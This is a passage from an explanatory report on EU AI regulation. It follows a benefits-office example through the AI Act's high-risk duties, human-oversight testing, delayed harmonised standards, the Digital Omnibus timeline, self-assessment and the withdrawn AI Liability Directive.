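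It is unclear whether the network gave its planned tutorial on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022. The proposal aimed to give people harmed by AI the same routes to compensation as other victims, according to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. It dealt with fault-based claims, while a revised Product Liability Directive was to cover no-fault claims against manufacturers. The Commission later abandoned the AI Liability Directive, but the revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. The new law counts software as a product, which settles a question Hildebrandt had raised in her slides.

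### The ethics strand

The work in Umeå included two projects prompted by Russia's war against Ukraine. One was about assessing the trustworthiness of public information on Ukrainian migration to Europe. In the other, people and machines were to work together to analyse content about the war. Umeå University presents both projects in an article about Nina Khairova, a visiting professor who had fled the war. The article also describes the network and its ethics theme.

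Like the benefits system, a program that rates information can make two kinds of mistake, and someone has to decide which is worse. It can let a false rumour about refugees pass, or flag a refugee's true account as unreliable. These mistakes are harder to measure than those in the benefits system, because an investigation can usually establish whether a claim was fraudulent, while informed people may go on disagreeing about whether a source deserves trust. This is a good reason to keep people involved in the analysis, provided they can overrule the program.

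HumanE-AI-Net also shared a special issue with two other EU-funded projects: TAILOR, a research network on trustworthy AI, and AI4EU, which built an online platform for European AI research. HumanE-AI-Net posted descriptions and results of its microprojects on that platform.

CORDIS lists nearly 70 microprojects and 82 publications in the first 18 months, but these figures cover the whole network, and CORDIS gives no separate count for this theme. One of the major results it lists is a broader definition of trustworthy and explainable AI. Under this definition, a system must meet technical specifications, and people, individually and as a society, must also feel that they understand it and be comfortable trusting it.

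The broader definition corrects a fault, because an explanation that meets a specification may mean nothing to the person who receives it. But feeling comfortable with a system does little to protect that person. The mother in the benefits example might find the office's system clear and pleasant to use, and believe the 95% figure. To defend herself, she needs to know that most of the people the system flags are innocent.

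## How does the work relate to the AI Act as it takes effect?

HumanE-AI-Net taught the AI Act while it was still a proposal, but there is little evidence that the network helped to shape it. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* mentions a panel on AI regulation, held in the network's first 18 months, with Eva Kaili, then a member of the European Parliament. It also says that several of the network's researchers were experts for the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum that shortlisted the network among 30 promising initiatives in responsible AI. It doesn't mention the network commenting on the proposal or helping to write technical standards, though such a short summary could easily have left these out.

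A clearer link is through Virginia Dignum, who later led the theme. She belonged to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines contain seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight, and the Act's preamble refers to them. Dignum therefore contributed to ideas behind the Act, but the theme did not do so through this group, which finished its work in the summer of 2020, before the network began. Shared words such as "transparency" and "oversight" are not evidence of a further link, since the network and the lawmakers could both have taken them from the guidelines.

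### What the Act requires of a high-risk system

Several of the Act's duties fit the idea of "legal protection by design" because they make a system testable or help people to challenge it, though the Act does not use the term. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks this year's changes in the full text. Older commentary often uses the article numbers from the proposal, where post-market monitoring, for example, was Article 61 instead of 72.

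Suppose a company develops a system that helps a benefits office decide on claims. Under Article 9, the company must manage risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety for as long as the system is in use. It must identify the risks it can reasonably foresee, including those from misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance. This stops the company from picking a flattering metric after seeing the results, but it still chooses the metrics and thresholds itself.

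Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The company must also document where the data came from and look for biases that could harm people's rights. To find these biases, it may need data on claimants' ethnic origin or health, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets out an exception in a new Article 4a. The company may use such data if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The Omnibus extends the exception to deployers, so the office may run its own bias check but does not have to.

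The company must write technical documentation that lets authorities assess compliance (Article 11), and the system must record events automatically (Article 12). Both the company and the office must keep these logs for at least six months. That is short for a legal dispute, and a mother who first objects to the office and then goes to court could find that the logs have been deleted, unless another law requires the office to keep them longer. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company must state its accuracy metrics in the instructions, but these may not be the metrics the office needs.

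Article 43 covers conformity assessment, the check that a system meets these requirements before it goes on the market. For most high-risk uses, including decisions about benefits, the company does this check itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already need outside assessment under existing product law, such as many medical devices.

Before first use, the office must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights (Article 27). This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The office must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. It must report the results to the regulator, but need not consult claimants. One goal of the 2019 research plan was for affected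 people to be able to contest such assessments. Once the system is in use, the company must keep collecting data on how well it works (Article 72).

Articles 85 and 86 give rights directly to people. Anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator. The authority must take the complaint into account but need not rule on it. A person significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The mother could use that explanation to challenge the decision in court, though neither right itself lets her overturn it.

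### Human oversight, from proposal to test

The duty of human oversight in Article 14 is hard to turn into a test. The 2021 proposal required providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers were to "fully understand" what a system can and cannot do, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, and be able to override its output or stop it. The final article keeps this list but changes "fully understand" to "properly understand", which is more realistic, especially for deep learning systems.

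Lawmakers made a larger change in the rules for deployers. The proposal let deployers organise oversight largely as they saw fit, but Article 26 now requires them to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An override button is of little use to a caseworker who has two minutes per file or whose manager discourages her from pressing it.

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. They are European standards that companies may follow voluntarily. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that those who follow it comply with the duties it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The Commission listed criteria for reviewing such standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Under these criteria,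 tests should be reproducible, and requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should concern the product rather than the company's competence. A standard should also avoid interpreting the law.

A standard on oversight can hardly satisfy all of these, because its writers have to choose one reading of "effectively oversee" to make it testable. Effective oversight also depends heavily on the caseworker's skill and time, which lie outside the product.

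*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checks that people can use in the meantime. It starts with the expert group's seven requirements and adds quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. It splits these 11 requirements into 48 smaller ones and assigns 66 checks to them, using sources such as the GDPR, international standards, an auditors' manual and research papers. Each check is either a control, which examines procedures, documents and safeguards, or a test, which measures how a system behaves. The paper also classifies each check by whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

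All seven of their checks on human oversight are controls. For example, one confirms that an operator can take over at any time, and another confirms that logs would reveal tampering. Three concern consent, preferences and opting out. Article 14 does not require these, and they do little to help someone who needs the benefit.

An office could pass all seven even if its caseworkers approve whatever the system suggests. A tester could check for this by adding claims with known errors to their normal work. If the caseworkers corrected only 10 of 50 wrongly flagged claims, oversight would mostly fail even though they could override the system. The Act sets no minimum share, so someone would still have to decide what is good enough.

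Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, and five of those concern robustness and accuracy. One of the other tests compares how a system treats protected groups. A single control covers whether users can report problems or contest outcomes.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their list of checks to a system at the Swedish truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The results are less specific than the checks. For manual override, they report that people can correct the system during development, but the check is about control during operation. For contesting outcomes, they describe an internal interface for flagging false alarms. They also mix completed work, such as simulated attacks, with recommendations, and do not mark any check as passed or failed. The case shows that the list can be used to organise evidence, but not that it can be used to identify a system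 that breaks the law. A benefits system would have been a harder test, because the people it affects are outside the organisation.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the design duties in Articles 9 to 15 applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Its two main stated reasons are that the standards and the national authorities were late.

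| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans, and the duty to support staff's knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for sexual images made without consent and child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, education, policing or benefits |
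| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys |

The delay includes the impact assessments under Article 27. The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring, complaints and explanations have formally applied since August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are also postponed, so the right to an explanation probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Until then, the mother has to rely on the GDPR and national law. People can already complain about breaches of rules in force, such as the bans.

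The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before its compliance date only once someone significantly changes the system's design. Until then, the company may keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the mother could wait until then for full protection. An employer's system for screening job applicants has no final deadline, which gives its maker a reason to release it early and leave the design alone.

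The standards may not be ready by the new dates either. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and set a target of making the standards available by the end of 2026.

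The Commission has so far cited one harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. It announced the citation on 19 October 2026, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. The other standards were still in development that month, according to European Parliament Research. A company can therefore gain a presumption of compliance for its quality management, but not yet for its data or human oversight.

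The Commission had earlier rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the same duty because the standard defines "risk" differently from the Act. Many of Buscemi and colleagues' checks on risk management and record-keeping draw on that standard, so a company that passes them cannot assume it complies with the Act.

### Self-assessment and private standards

In 2021 Nathalie Smuha, Karen Yeung and five colleagues responded to the proposal in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*. Smuha had coordinated the Commission's expert group, and Yeung had been a member. The seven argued that a method built for product safety does not suit fundamental rights, and that the proposal gave companies too much freedom to judge themselves and affected people no right to complain or seek redress.

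Lawmakers responded to part of this by adding Articles 27, 85 and 86, but they kept self-assessment. In their 2025 chapter on the final Act, Smuha and Yeung still object that the Act leaves crucial regulatory tasks to providers without adequate oversight or redress.

The best argument for self-assessment is that the company knows its system best and qualified outside assessors are scarce. The company must also keep evidence for regulators, who can fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, if it breaks its duties (smaller firms face lower limits). But self-assessment works only if regulators check, and the Omnibus makes some scrutiny harder. A company may decide that its system is exempt from the high-risk rules, unless the system profiles people. It must still list such a system in an EU database, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons.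 Unlike regulators, journalists and claimants cannot ask for the full assessment.

The other complaint concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, took it to the Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The group argues that the public should therefore know whom the experts writing them work for and be able to read the minutes of their meetings. It also says a few large companies dominate the work.

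The European Commission replied that a draft standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, and that releasing working papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission also pointed to a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, in which more than half of the experts were from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

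The reply is fairly convincing about legal control. The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests it is willing to do so. The reply is less convincing about participation, because the Commission admits it has no official statistics and cannot see who employs the experts. An "independent" consultant may have corporate clients, which is why the group wants consultants to name their clients. Participation numbers are also a weak measure of influence. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, not only those on AI.

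This matters for legal protection by design because Hildebrandt wants democratic procedures to determine what the protection covers. If a standard defines effective oversight, a private committee has made part of that decision. A court can find that a system breaks the Act even if its maker followed the standard, but only if someone brings a case. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that the complaint had some success. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards bodies work.

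Anyone who brings a case cannot rely on the proposed AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year. The revised Product Liability Directive has similar rules on evidence and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not for benefits that an office wrongly stopped.
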